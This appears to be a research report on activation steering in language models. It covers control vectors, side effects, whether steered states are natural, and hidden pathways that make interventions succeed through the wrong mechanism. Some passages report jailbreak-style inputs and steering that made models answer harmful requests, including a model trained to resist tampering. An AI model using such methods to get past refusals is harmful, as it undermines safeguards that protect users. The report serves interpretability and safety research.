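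Eronen adds that psychologists can realistically hold confounding variables fixed only for groups, and that findings about groups do not show what causes what in an individual. Steering researchers can avoid that problem by rerunning one model on one prompt, but this does not prevent fat-handedness, because the same vector causes both the wanted and unwanted changes.

When separate influences add up, weights show how much each one contributes:

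effect on behaviour = τm + γu

Here m is how far the vector moves the target, u is how far it moves something else, and τ and γ are the effects of one unit of each on behaviour. Suppose a "sadness" vector raises sadness by 1 and general unpleasantness by 0.6. If τ is 0.2 and γ is 0.5, the effect is

(0.2 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5

Unpleasantness accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5, so a researcher who credited sadness with the whole effect would overestimate its influence by a factor of 2.5, even after a successful manipulation check. Testing a higher steering strength doesn't reveal the error. Doubling the strength raises sadness's contribution to 0.4 and unpleasantness's to 0.6. The total of 1.0 fits a dose-response relationship, but unpleasantness still accounts for three-fifths of it.

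The second term can also hide a real effect. If unpleasantness made the model *less* likely to give up (γ = −0.5), the total would be −0.1, and sadness would seem to make the model persist. Something similar may have happened with Fan's reversed lack-of-control vector, which changed the desire for predictability even though the writing tasks had not reliably changed it.

### What each control vector rules out

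Random vectors of equal norm are the usual control, but they are a weak test of the effects of unpleasantness because they have almost no component along the "unpleasantness" direction. In n dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√n. For a model with 3,584-dimensional activations, that is about 0.017, so a random vector typically moves the activation less than 2% as far along the "unpleasantness" direction as a vector of equal norm pointing straight along it.

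To find out whether unpleasantness matters, a researcher needs a control vector that contains it. The table continues the invented example with four vectors of equal length:

| Vector | Change in sadness | Change in unpleasantness | Effect on giving up | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any edit of this size has the effect |
| Surprise (related concept) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any emotional content has the effect |
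| Fear (same valence) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Any unpleasant content has the effect |

The fear vector shows that 0.3 of the 0.5 can occur without sadness. A team that used only the random and surprise vectors would attribute the full 0.5 to sadness.

Subtracting 0.3 from 0.5 gives the right answer here because the fear vector raises unpleasantness exactly as much as the sadness vector. Vectors of equal length won't always do this, so researchers should measure how unpleasant each vector makes the text and adjust the strengths to match. Fear also differs from sadness in arousal, which might explain the remaining 0.2. Of the other 26 words that Llama rated, only "disappointment" was, like sadness, below zero on both pleasantness and arousal. But disappointment may involve some sadness, so subtracting its effect could remove part of the target too. Using several controls that each differ from sadness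 in a different way is safer.

A control vector also has to produce its intended effect, because a "fear" vector that doesn't make text more fearful is little better as a control than a random one. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) tests this for vectors that represent concepts other than valence. With each vector active, the model had to choose between two one-word answers. The vector shifted the choice in the intended direction in most cases, but not all.

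Some vectors pass demanding tests of this kind. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) require, for example, that a "Paris" vector make words for Paris more probable relative to words for Tokyo, that a "Tokyo" vector do the reverse, and that random vectors do neither. They chose the layer and steering strength using some concepts and tested the others. In each of five Qwen3 models, between 71% and 100% of 24 concepts passed. Objects, people and cities gave stronger effects than abstract concepts, so the results may be less encouraging for emotions.

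*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that emotion vectors have a selective effect in models that label the emotion in a picture. In one model, adding an emotion's vector raised the log probability of that emotion by about 5 on two sets of images, while the log probabilities of the other five emotions fell on average. The fall is weaker evidence than the rise because probabilities must add up to 1, so a large gain for one label lowers the total for the rest. The average can also hide a rise in one of the five emotions, so for a sadness vector, the change in fear or disgust would be more informative.

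### Vectors that share most of their content

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, turn the related-concept control into a formal test. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector was the activations under an instruction to apply the framework minus those under a neutral instruction. They then steered three open models on moral dilemmas and scored every answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework.

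Telling a model which framework to use raised the score for that framework and lowered the score for its rival, and the two changes differed by 0.75 to 1 point. The steering vectors moved both scores in the same direction. Even at the highest strength in the main experiment, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors differed by only a few hundredths of a point in their effect on either score. Between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were identical word for word.

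Two vectors can produce identical answers because neither had any effect. In Qwen, most of the identical answers matched the unsteered answer, so they are poor evidence of a shared effect. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of them differed from the unsteered answer, which means both vectors had changed the text in the same way. The scores also moved together when Xu and Sun raised the steering strength to twice the size of the natural difference between the instructions, so weak steering doesn't explain the result.

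The explanation lies in the subtraction. An instruction to apply Kantian ethics differs from a neutral instruction in asking for an ethical framework at all and in asking for that particular one. Xu and Sun split the two vectors into a shared part s and a specific part d:

Kantian vector = s + d

utilitarian vector = s − d

The part specific to each vector made up only 5% to 8% of its squared length. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as the vector for an instruction to use some unnamed ethical framework. Comparing the vectors with a random one would not have revealed this problem. Similarly, in one of the two models that Shih and colleagues tested, vectors for the wrong tasks worked as well as the vector for the right one, while a random vector had much less effect.

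The recipe sometimes works. When Xu and Sun used it for optimistic and pessimistic tones, the vectors had less in common, and each moved the text towards its own tone. So researchers have to repeat the comparison for each pair of concepts.

Emotion vectors can have the same problem if they are made by subtracting neutral texts from emotional ones, because the emotional texts differ from the neutral ones in being emotional at all, as well as in expressing a particular emotion. Sun, Yan and colleagues made their vectors this way, using short texts that people had labelled with emotions. They added six of the vectors to Llama while it responded to the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Without steering, Llama refused 86.5% of the requests.

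| Vector | Valence rating | Arousal rating | Refusals at strength 0.1 | Refusals at strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.87 | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| Excitement | 0.87 | 0.93 | 90.5% | 93.8% |
| Anger | −0.67 | 0.87 | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| Fear | −0.70 | 0.80 | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| Disgust | −0.80 | 0.73 | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Sadness | −0.80 | −0.60 | 93.0% | 98.5% |

Every vector raised refusals, including joy. Testing only sadness could have suggested that sadness makes the model more cautious. Random controls would have seemed to support that conclusion, because random directions stayed within 2 to 3 percentage points of the unsteered refusal rate in the main refusal experiments.

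Valence and arousal don't explain the pattern either. In the same study, steering towards higher arousal lowered refusals, so joy and excitement should have lowered them too. One possible reason they didn't is that the researchers subtracted the average of all the emotion vectors before they looked for the valence and arousal directions, while the six vectors in the table still contain that average. Whatever separates emotional texts from neutral ones may raise refusals regardless of the emotion. Refusals were also already at 86.5%, which left little room for differences between the emotions to appear.

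The valence and arousal directions were at right angles, but steering along the valence direction also changed arousal. At the highest strength, steering towards pleasantness raised the arousal of Llama's text by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about as much as steering towards arousal did (0.50). Steering towards unpleasantness raised it by 0.22. Sun, Yan and colleagues point out that people tend to rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant language as more intense than neutral language. If so, anyone who uses this vector to study pleasantness will also change intensity, however carefully they separate the two directions.

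### Side effects across many behaviours

Researchers can test only the rival explanations they have thought of. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked more broadly by building a vector for each of 67 behaviours, such as giving concise answers or admitting uncertainty. In each of three models, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. Another language model then scored the steered answers from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

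Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, which is about 22 to 33 per vector. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Most side effects in this study therefore came from the vectors' content rather than from the disturbance of adding a vector.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in effects, ranging from terse answers to longer, fuller ones with more explanation and initiative. In unsteered answers, the leading pattern explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variation, so the judge's habits and the choice of behaviours don't fully explain the result. The invented "frustration" vector may cause corner-cutting simply by making the model terse, since terse code leaves things out. A vector for terseness would be a good control.

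Researchers sometimes look for side effects by measuring the angle between two vectors, which takes much less computation than running the model. Ong and colleagues found that the best of several such measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that the side effects depend on which of the two vectors is used to steer, and the angle doesn't capture this. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

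A second broad study, *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), uses 17 datasets to measure how much other behaviours change when researchers steer only one. Its measure, *entanglement*, is the root mean square of the changes in the other behaviours' scores. If four other scores change by +6, −8, 0 and 0 percentage points, the entanglement is √((36 + 64 + 0 + 0)/4) = 5 points.

In three models steered on harmfulness, hallucination or bias, social behaviours such as flattery changed the most, along with moral and political judgments. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%. Researchers often test whether a steered model can still do mathematics or science, but side effects are smallest there. The direction of a side effect can also depend on the model. Steering against one kind of hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning.

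Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three things that a specific vector should leave alone:

- *General specificity*: fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same.
- *Control specificity*: closely related behaviours stay the same.
- *Robust specificity*: those related behaviours still stay the same under unusual or hostile input.

Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight included a test of the first kind, two included the second and none included the third. In their own experiments, they tried to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife. The related behaviour was refusing requests that are harmful.

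In Llama-3.1-8B, the standard difference-of-averages vector raised compliance with the harmless requests from 84% to 92%. The safety score on harmful requests fell only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.93. When the harmful requests came with text designed to get around the model's safeguards, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.27. All five steering methods lowered the score under such attacks in all four models, although the researchers had included refusals of harmful requests when building the vectors.

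In the formula, u may be large while γ is close to zero on the prompts a researcher happens to test. An unchanged score on related behaviour shows that the vector did no visible damage on those prompts, but harder prompts may reveal a change.

Steering can also damage the text itself. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 personas, traits and styles. A language model scored the coherence of the answers at 49.3 out of 100, compared with about 88 when the same behaviour was requested with a prompt. Relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. These scores show that answers were much less coherent and relevant with steering than with prompting. They don't show exactly how much steering reduced coherence, because the comparison is not with unsteered, unprompted models.

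As Bas and Novak increased steering strength, coherence fell steadily, while the target trait first rose and then fell. Reduced coherence could therefore explain failures on programming tasks that a researcher attributes to frustration. Random vectors of equal norm only partly control for this, since they may reduce coherence less than the steering vector does. A team could also strengthen the random vectors until coherence fell by the same amount, and then compare the failures.

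An improved score can also hide side effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social stereotypes reduced stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. An overall measure of bias did not distinguish between the two effects.

### Does the vector change a state or just promote words?

Sun, Yan and colleagues propose that emotion-related vectors affect refusals through what they call *lexical mediation*. In their tests, 83.4% of Llama's refusals began with "I", usually as part of "I can't", compared with 4.6% of compliant answers, which more often began with words such as "Here" or "Yes".

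In its last step, a transformer scores each token by multiplying the final activation with that token's list of numbers. The lists for typical refusal words lean towards low valence and low arousal, while those for compliance words lean more towards high valence. Adding a valence or arousal vector can therefore directly favour one group of words. Steering towards high arousal at a strength of 0.3 lowered the log odds of starting with a refusal word instead of a compliance word by 5.63, and reduced refusals from 86.5% to 59.5%.

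A refusal has to start somehow, so first words and refusals can be expected to change together. To test whether the words affect refusals, the researchers saved the scores of 21 typical words at the start of the answer and froze them for the rest of it. Without steering, this cut refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing the scores of 21 random words had no effect. With mild steering towards low arousal, freezing the typical words' scores cut refusals from 90.0% to 44.0%.

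Sun, Yan and colleagues conclude that steering works through these words, but their results don't establish this. Steering raised refusals by 3.5 points when the words were free to vary (from 86.5% to 90.0%) and by 18 points when they were frozen (from 26.0% to 44.0%). If steering worked through these words, freezing them should have shrunk its effect. However, the saved scores may already have included the vector's influence on the first word, in which case freezing them did not remove that influence. Freezing "I" at the high score it has as a first word could also make the model repeat it and produce text that no longer counts as a refusal. Freezing a random word at a low score would not cause this problem. A better test would replace the scores of these words in a steered run with their scores at the same positions in an unsteered run.

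The vectors also changed sycophancy, measured as how often the model picked the answer that matched the user's stated opinion. On one set of political questions, steering towards low arousal lowered this rate from 78% to 61%. The questions were multiple-choice, so favouring words like "Here" over "I can't" doesn't obviously explain the drop. Sun, Yan and colleagues do not claim that making certain words more likely is the only mechanism.

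If a steering vector works by promoting particular words, researchers could disagree about what that means. On one view, the effect is an artifact, because a vector that makes "I can't" more likely in every text changes what the model writes without changing its assessment of the request. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes an equivalent problem with answer labels. If most of a model's mistakes are on questions where it should have answered "no", a vector that makes "no" more likely on every question will correct many of them and appear to improve the model's reasoning. The paper recommends checking whether accuracy collapses on questions the model already got right, and measuring the cosine between the vector and the output directions of the labels.

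On the other view, any state that affects a language model's behaviour must make some tokens more probable, because the model acts only by writing tokens. A person's irritation can be real and still show in how quickly they say "no". Some evidence from ordinary input fits this view. When Sun, Yan and colleagues put sentences such as "Your friend Bob is sick" before a request, Llama's activations moved towards low valence and low arousal, and the sentence that moved them furthest raised refusals by 30%. This is only weak evidence that the same mechanism operates without steering, because the sentences may change much else as well.

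Both views accept that the effect comes through words, but they differ on whether it depends on the situation. A vector's direct effect on a given word is the same in every text, apart from the rescaling step. But the effect of sadness should depend on the text, making "sorry" more likely in a letter of condolence but not in a recipe.

Researchers could separate the two routes by adding the vector at a middle layer and subtracting it again after the last one. Later layers would still compute from it, but it would no longer directly affect the choice of words. They could also add the vector only after the last layer, which leaves only the direct effect. If that alone changes refusals as much as ordinary steering does, researchers need not assume that the vector induced an emotion. If adding and then subtracting the vector also changes refusals, later layers have made some use of it, although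 they may still be favouring the same few words in every text. The test with ambiguous stories and shuffled answer letters would help show whether they are.

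## Does steering put the model in a state it could reach by itself?

Later layers may make real use of a steering vector even if no text would produce the resulting activation. Their use of the vector therefore doesn't establish claim 3, that some ordinary input would put the model in the same state.

An activation can be off-distribution even when each of its numbers is ordinary, because the combination may be rare. For example, a height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg are both fairly common, but few people have both. On a plot of people's heights and weights, the points form a long, narrow band, and that combination lies well outside it. If activations had only two numbers each, those from millions of natural runs at one layer might form a similar band.

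Steering moves every point the same distance in the same direction. If the vector runs along the band, a short push keeps most points inside it, but a long enough push moves them past its end. Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, so there are many more ways to leave the band.

### Can a prompt produce a steered activation?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, steering almost always puts the model in a state that no prompt can produce. "Non-surjective" means that the mapping from prompts to activations does not reach every possible activation.

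Vocabulary and prompt length are both limited, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Each prompt produces one activation per token at a given layer, so the activations that prompts can produce are also finite in number, and they form separate points in a continuous space. A prompt can match a steered activation exactly only if adding the steering vector to one of these points lands exactly on another.

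That would be a remarkable coincidence for a random vector, but researchers compute steering vectors from the model's own activations. To cover this case, the proof assumes that:

- the model's MLPs use a smooth function such as GELU or tanh (strictly, a real-analytic one, which near every point equals its own Taylor series)
- the model's parameters started at random values, drawn from a distribution such as a bell curve
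- training took a finite number of steps
- prompts consist of ordinary tokens, not arbitrary numbers fed in as if they were tokens
- the vector is a difference of averages over two fixed sets of at least two texts each, the texts vary in length, and no token position holds the same token in every text of a set.

The proof takes two different prompts and steers the model on the first. Let g be the squared distance between the steered activation on the first prompt and the natural activation on the second, so g = 0 means an exact match. The model's activations are real-analytic functions of its parameters. The steering vector is too, because it is the difference between two averages of activations. Therefore g is also a real-analytic function of the parameters.

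A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that a random draw has zero probability of landing in it. For example, x² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a number drawn from a bell curve has zero probability of being either. So it is enough to find one setting of the parameters at which g is not zero.

Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand. If the two tokens are at different positions, they switch off every layer so that the activation depends only on position. A match would then require every text in one set to have one length and every text in the other set to have another, which the assumptions rule out. Other constructions cover the remaining cases. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the chance that any pair matches is also zero. An earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues extends the argument from random parameters to trained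 ones.

A researcher could make a steered activation match a natural one by choosing a vector that equals the difference between two prompts' activations. But a further theorem shows that the steered and natural runs would then almost surely differ at the next token.

The last assumption, read strictly, is false for chat models because their prompts all start with the same formatting tokens. But the proof uses it only to rule out a much rarer coincidence, so this gap can probably be fixed.

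The experimental results are consistent with the theorem. The experiments used three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, a refusal vector and an "evil" persona vector, with ten prompts for each vector. A search algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at each position until one reproduced the recorded activation. It recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. When the researchers instead accepted the closest token at each position, they usually recovered the prompt they had steered, even at high steering strengths. Steering had not moved the activation close to that of another prompt, at least not one of the same length.

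They also tried longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often stopped refusing, much as it did under steering. Yet its activations were further from the steered activations than they were with no examples in the prompt. A prompt and a vector can therefore produce similar behaviour through different internal states.

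### What an exact mismatch shows

Read literally, claim 3 is false for almost every steered run, but it would be false even if the steering vector were a billionth of its usual length and changed nothing the model wrote. The theorem applies to random vectors as well as meaningful ones, so researchers can't use it to tell good vectors from bad ones. It also concerns exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Mishra and colleagues say that it does not cover models stored in coarsely rounded form, and they leave for future work how close steered activations come to natural ones.

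Their distances to the 64-example prompts are hard to interpret for a related reason. These prompts change the topic, length and style of the context as well as the model's willingness to comply, and the overall distance includes the effects of all these changes. A steered activation could be far from a natural one and still match it in the few directions that affect refusal.

The theorem counts against a common inference in safety research, that if steering makes a model misbehave, some prompt could make it misbehave in the same way. In experiments, how much more steering achieved than a forced first word depended on the model. When the researchers forced Llama-3-8B-Instruct to begin its answer with "Here", the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 4% to 93%, and steering raised it to 99%. In a version trained to resist internal tampering, the forced word had no effect (0%), but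 steering still worked on 91% of requests. A different prompt might succeed where "Here" failed, so this is evidence of a gap between steering and this one trick, not between steering and prompting in general.

For claims about mechanisms, a more useful version of claim 3 is that the steered state differs from natural states only in ways that don't affect the conclusion.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

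Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, distinguish which differences between edited and natural states matter. They first show that an edit can easily push a state outside the natural range, even when it uses only values from natural runs.

Suppose that the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around the point (0, 0). Two of them lie on its edge, at (r, 0) and (0, r). A researcher takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, which gives (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

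√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

The new point is well outside the disc, although each coordinate is a value that occurs naturally. The same problem arises for nearly every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, where each coordinate can take any of its values whatever the others are. Steering can move points out of the disc even more easily, since adding any vector longer than 2r moves every point in the disc outside it.

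Grant and colleagues also found such divergence in real models with three common methods, including one that adds a difference of averages. They call it *harmless* if later layers ignore it. In symbols, adding d is harmless to a later computation f if

f(h + d) = f(h)

for every activation h under study. In the two-number model from the start of this report, any change to the second number is harmless in this sense. A change can also be harmless because later layers use only part of the information. If they respond only to whether a number is positive, then replacing 5 with 2 makes no difference to them, even if 2 never occurs naturally alongside the activation's other values.

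Divergence is *pernicious* when it produces the expected behaviour by a route that natural runs never use. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network and an ordinary steering vector. The network receives four numbers and passes them to three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The model outputs "A" if the sum of the three units is above zero. Classes A and B each have two natural activations. Subtracting the B average from the A average gives the steering vector v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

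| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ + v = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ + v = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes the answer to "A" for both B inputs, but through different units, which the output alone would not reveal. With B₁, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is zero in all four natural runs. With B₂, it comes from unit 1, which the network also uses for A₁. Both steered activations are therefore off-distribution, but only the one for B₁ produces "A" through a unit that the network does not use in the natural runs. The vector points toward the average of the two A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), but that average makes all three units zero,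 so the network would not classify it as "A".

A hidden route may also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extension of the example, the network can also answer "C", depending on a number supplied by the context. When that number is 0.5, the steered B₁ still gives "A", but at 0.9 it gives "C", although the unsteered network would not answer "C" at that value. Testing a vector on one set of prompts could easily miss this.

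Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. For claim 1, that the vector changes behaviour, it doesn't matter which unit caused the change. But the success with B₁ is no evidence for claim 4, that the model itself uses this state to produce the behaviour. Stimulation likewise made the surgical patient laugh without amusement, which is not how a joke produces laughter.

### An earlier dispute over hidden routes

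Researchers were arguing about such cases in work on *patching* before anyone called them pernicious. In patching, a researcher copies all or part of an activation from one run into another. Subspace patching copies only the activation's value along a chosen direction, often one found by distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains the direction so that the copied value makes the model give the other run's answer.

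Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that such a direction can create a variable instead of finding one. Their toy network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and then computes its output as

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output but is zero for every input. The third carries the information from input to output. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two axes. The activation (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for input 5, even though the patch didn't change the third number. The patch worked because the difference in the first number between the two runs made the second number nonzero.

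They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". A trained direction inside one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, but copying that layer's entire activation increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which contain no learned information about names.

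A direction in the residual stream did much better, reducing the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after a similar removal. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because everything the model computes at a token passes through it, so no information can bypass the patch. If they are right, steering should also be less prone to the problem, since it is usually applied to the residual stream.

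In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, objected to the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to the toy network's third number, which everyone agrees carries the information. Removing the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output left only 20% of the effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore also reject the correct direction.

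Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and took this to mean that Makelov and colleagues had failed to find any structure. In a second experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, which risks overfitting. If someone found convincing examples of the claimed illusion, Wu and colleagues would regard them as "facts about how networks work" and not as illusions.

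The objection to the removal test is sound, and Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the roles of the toy network's directions depend on the choice of axes. But the objection doesn't explain why one direction in a layer has a large effect when copying the whole layer has no such effect. The low rate of changed answers doesn't explain this either, since several components can each contribute part of a preference.

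*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines this comparison between a part of an activation and the whole. It shows that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output back. Training a direction to have the largest possible effect selects such a part. Copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect at 4,630 places. A direction trained this way had a significant positive effect at 4,300 of them, though most of these effects were small. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

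But a large excess does not prove that a direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also has a larger effect than the whole (140.7% against 123.6%), while the misleading direction in their toy network has exactly the same effect as the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether to call the excess an illusion or a latent ability. Their comparison measures how much of an effect the network itself produces at that place.

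The kind of direction matters for steering. Steering vectors are usually untrained differences between averages, and patching along such directions had a smaller effect than copying the whole activation, about 0.88 times as large. But patching only sets the value along a direction to one that occurred in another run, whereas a researcher who steers can add any multiple of the vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz caution that their numbers do not carry over to steering.

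### Planting hidden routes to see who finds them

In a normal model, nobody knows which successful edits worked through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this problem by building hidden pathways into four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 1,405,500 interventions across 928 set-ups.

The models had to choose between two words. In the agreement task, "The keys near the cabinet" should lead to "are" and not "is". In the gender task, "The king from Paris said that" should lead to "he" and not "she". Each planted unit watched one direction u in the input x of a later layer and computed

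a = max(0, u · x − b)

The threshold b was slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any test prompt, so the unit stayed off in every natural run and did not change the model's answers. An intervention that pushed the later layer past the threshold would switch the unit on and shift the model's choice of word. Liu and Chen could then turn off the planted units and repeat the intervention. If it no longer produced the expected answer, it was a *wrong-mechanism success*.

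They planted four kinds of pathway. "Silent" pathways used new units, "hijack" pathways drove one existing neuron, and "distributed" pathways drove 64. "In-range" pathways spread their influence over 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only the combination was unnatural, like the height and weight in the opening picture.

The interventions ranged from copying a whole activation to several versions of DAS. Those that resemble ordinary steering added a difference of averages to the activation, at strengths up to 5. Unlike most steering, they edited a single token's activation to change a single-word answer.

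### Why distance is a poor guide

One way to detect edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism is to measure how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tested this by comparing wrong-mechanism successes with genuine ones. They scored the measure by the probability that it rates a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

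Neither the distance to the nearest natural activation nor the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby ones scored above 0.62 on either task. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking push change the decision, while a genuine success often takes a larger one.

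If this explanation is right, the low scores depend partly on how sensitive the planted pathways were. Distance might do better with pathways that only a very large push can trigger. When failed interventions were included, it also did better, with scores of 0.53 to 0.84, at finding interventions in which a planted pathway supplied most of the model's preference. Distance therefore has some use, but it doesn't help a researcher tell whether a successful intervention worked through a natural mechanism, since a small distance doesn't prove that it did and a large one may be harmless.

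### Checking what happens downstream

Liu and Chen propose a test that looks at later layers instead. They first record the range of each later MLP neuron in natural runs that gave the same answer as the edited run. They then repeat the edited run, forcing each neuron to stay within its range, and measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears:

hidden-pathway contribution = lost preference / typical natural preference

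Suppose an edited model prefers "she" to "he" by 4 units of log odds, but by only 1 unit when its neurons are kept within their natural range. If the typical preference in natural runs is 2 units, unusual activity contributed (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 times that preference. Harmless divergence scores zero because it leaves later neurons unchanged.

Range limits can't catch an in-range pathway by design, so a stricter version first moves each later layer's activity to a surface fitted through its 30 most similar natural counterparts. These are the average scores on the gender task for two of the four kinds of pathway:

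| Model | Pathway | Distance to fitted surface | Range limits | Fitted surface, then range limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Distributed | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 Small | In-range | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Distributed | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | In-range | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Distributed | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-6.9B | In-range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
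| Qwen2.5-7B | Distributed | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | In-range | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Range limits scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on silent, hijack and distributed pathways in every model and task. Liu and Chen treat this as a sanity check, since those pathways produce exactly the activity the test is designed to detect. In-range pathways are harder, and the stricter version of the test helped in both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task (0.85), but did no better than guessing on Qwen's gender task.

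The test restricts only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a route through attention or another token. It can also overestimate a hidden route's contribution if later layers react to the restriction itself. Individual scores are unstable too. Repeating one GPT-2 set-up on different hardware changed the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and one detector's score by 0.21.

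### What happened in unmodified models

Results from models with planted pathways support the warning by Makelov and colleagues about training directions for their effect. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task relied mainly on those planted pathways. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, whose own mechanism was easier to use, but it reached 76% in Qwen.

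This shows that training finds hidden routes when they exist, but not how often they exist in unmodified models. Liu and Chen looked in unmodified models for successful interventions whose hidden-pathway contribution was above 1. These made up at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen. Among successful interventions that resemble steering, the share was at most 0.2%.

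The exception was a restricted form of DAS, which cannot use the directions in which natural activations vary most or the direction that ordinary DAS finds. If the genuine signal lies in those directions, any success must come from elsewhere. In Qwen, with one or four main directions excluded, about 30% of the method's successes on the agreement task (49 of 154 and 47 of 155) had a contribution above 1. On the gender task, the share was 12% to 14%. All these cases occurred at one layer of the last token and involved neurons that are naturally active but were pushed outside their usual range.

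Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without planted pathways, nobody can confirm that the route was wrong. In Pythia-6.9B, with one main direction excluded, none of the restricted method's 2,232 successes showed the same sign. They take this to mean that the genuine signal extends beyond a few main directions. This supports Wu and colleagues' argument that a success in an unexpected place need not be an illusion.

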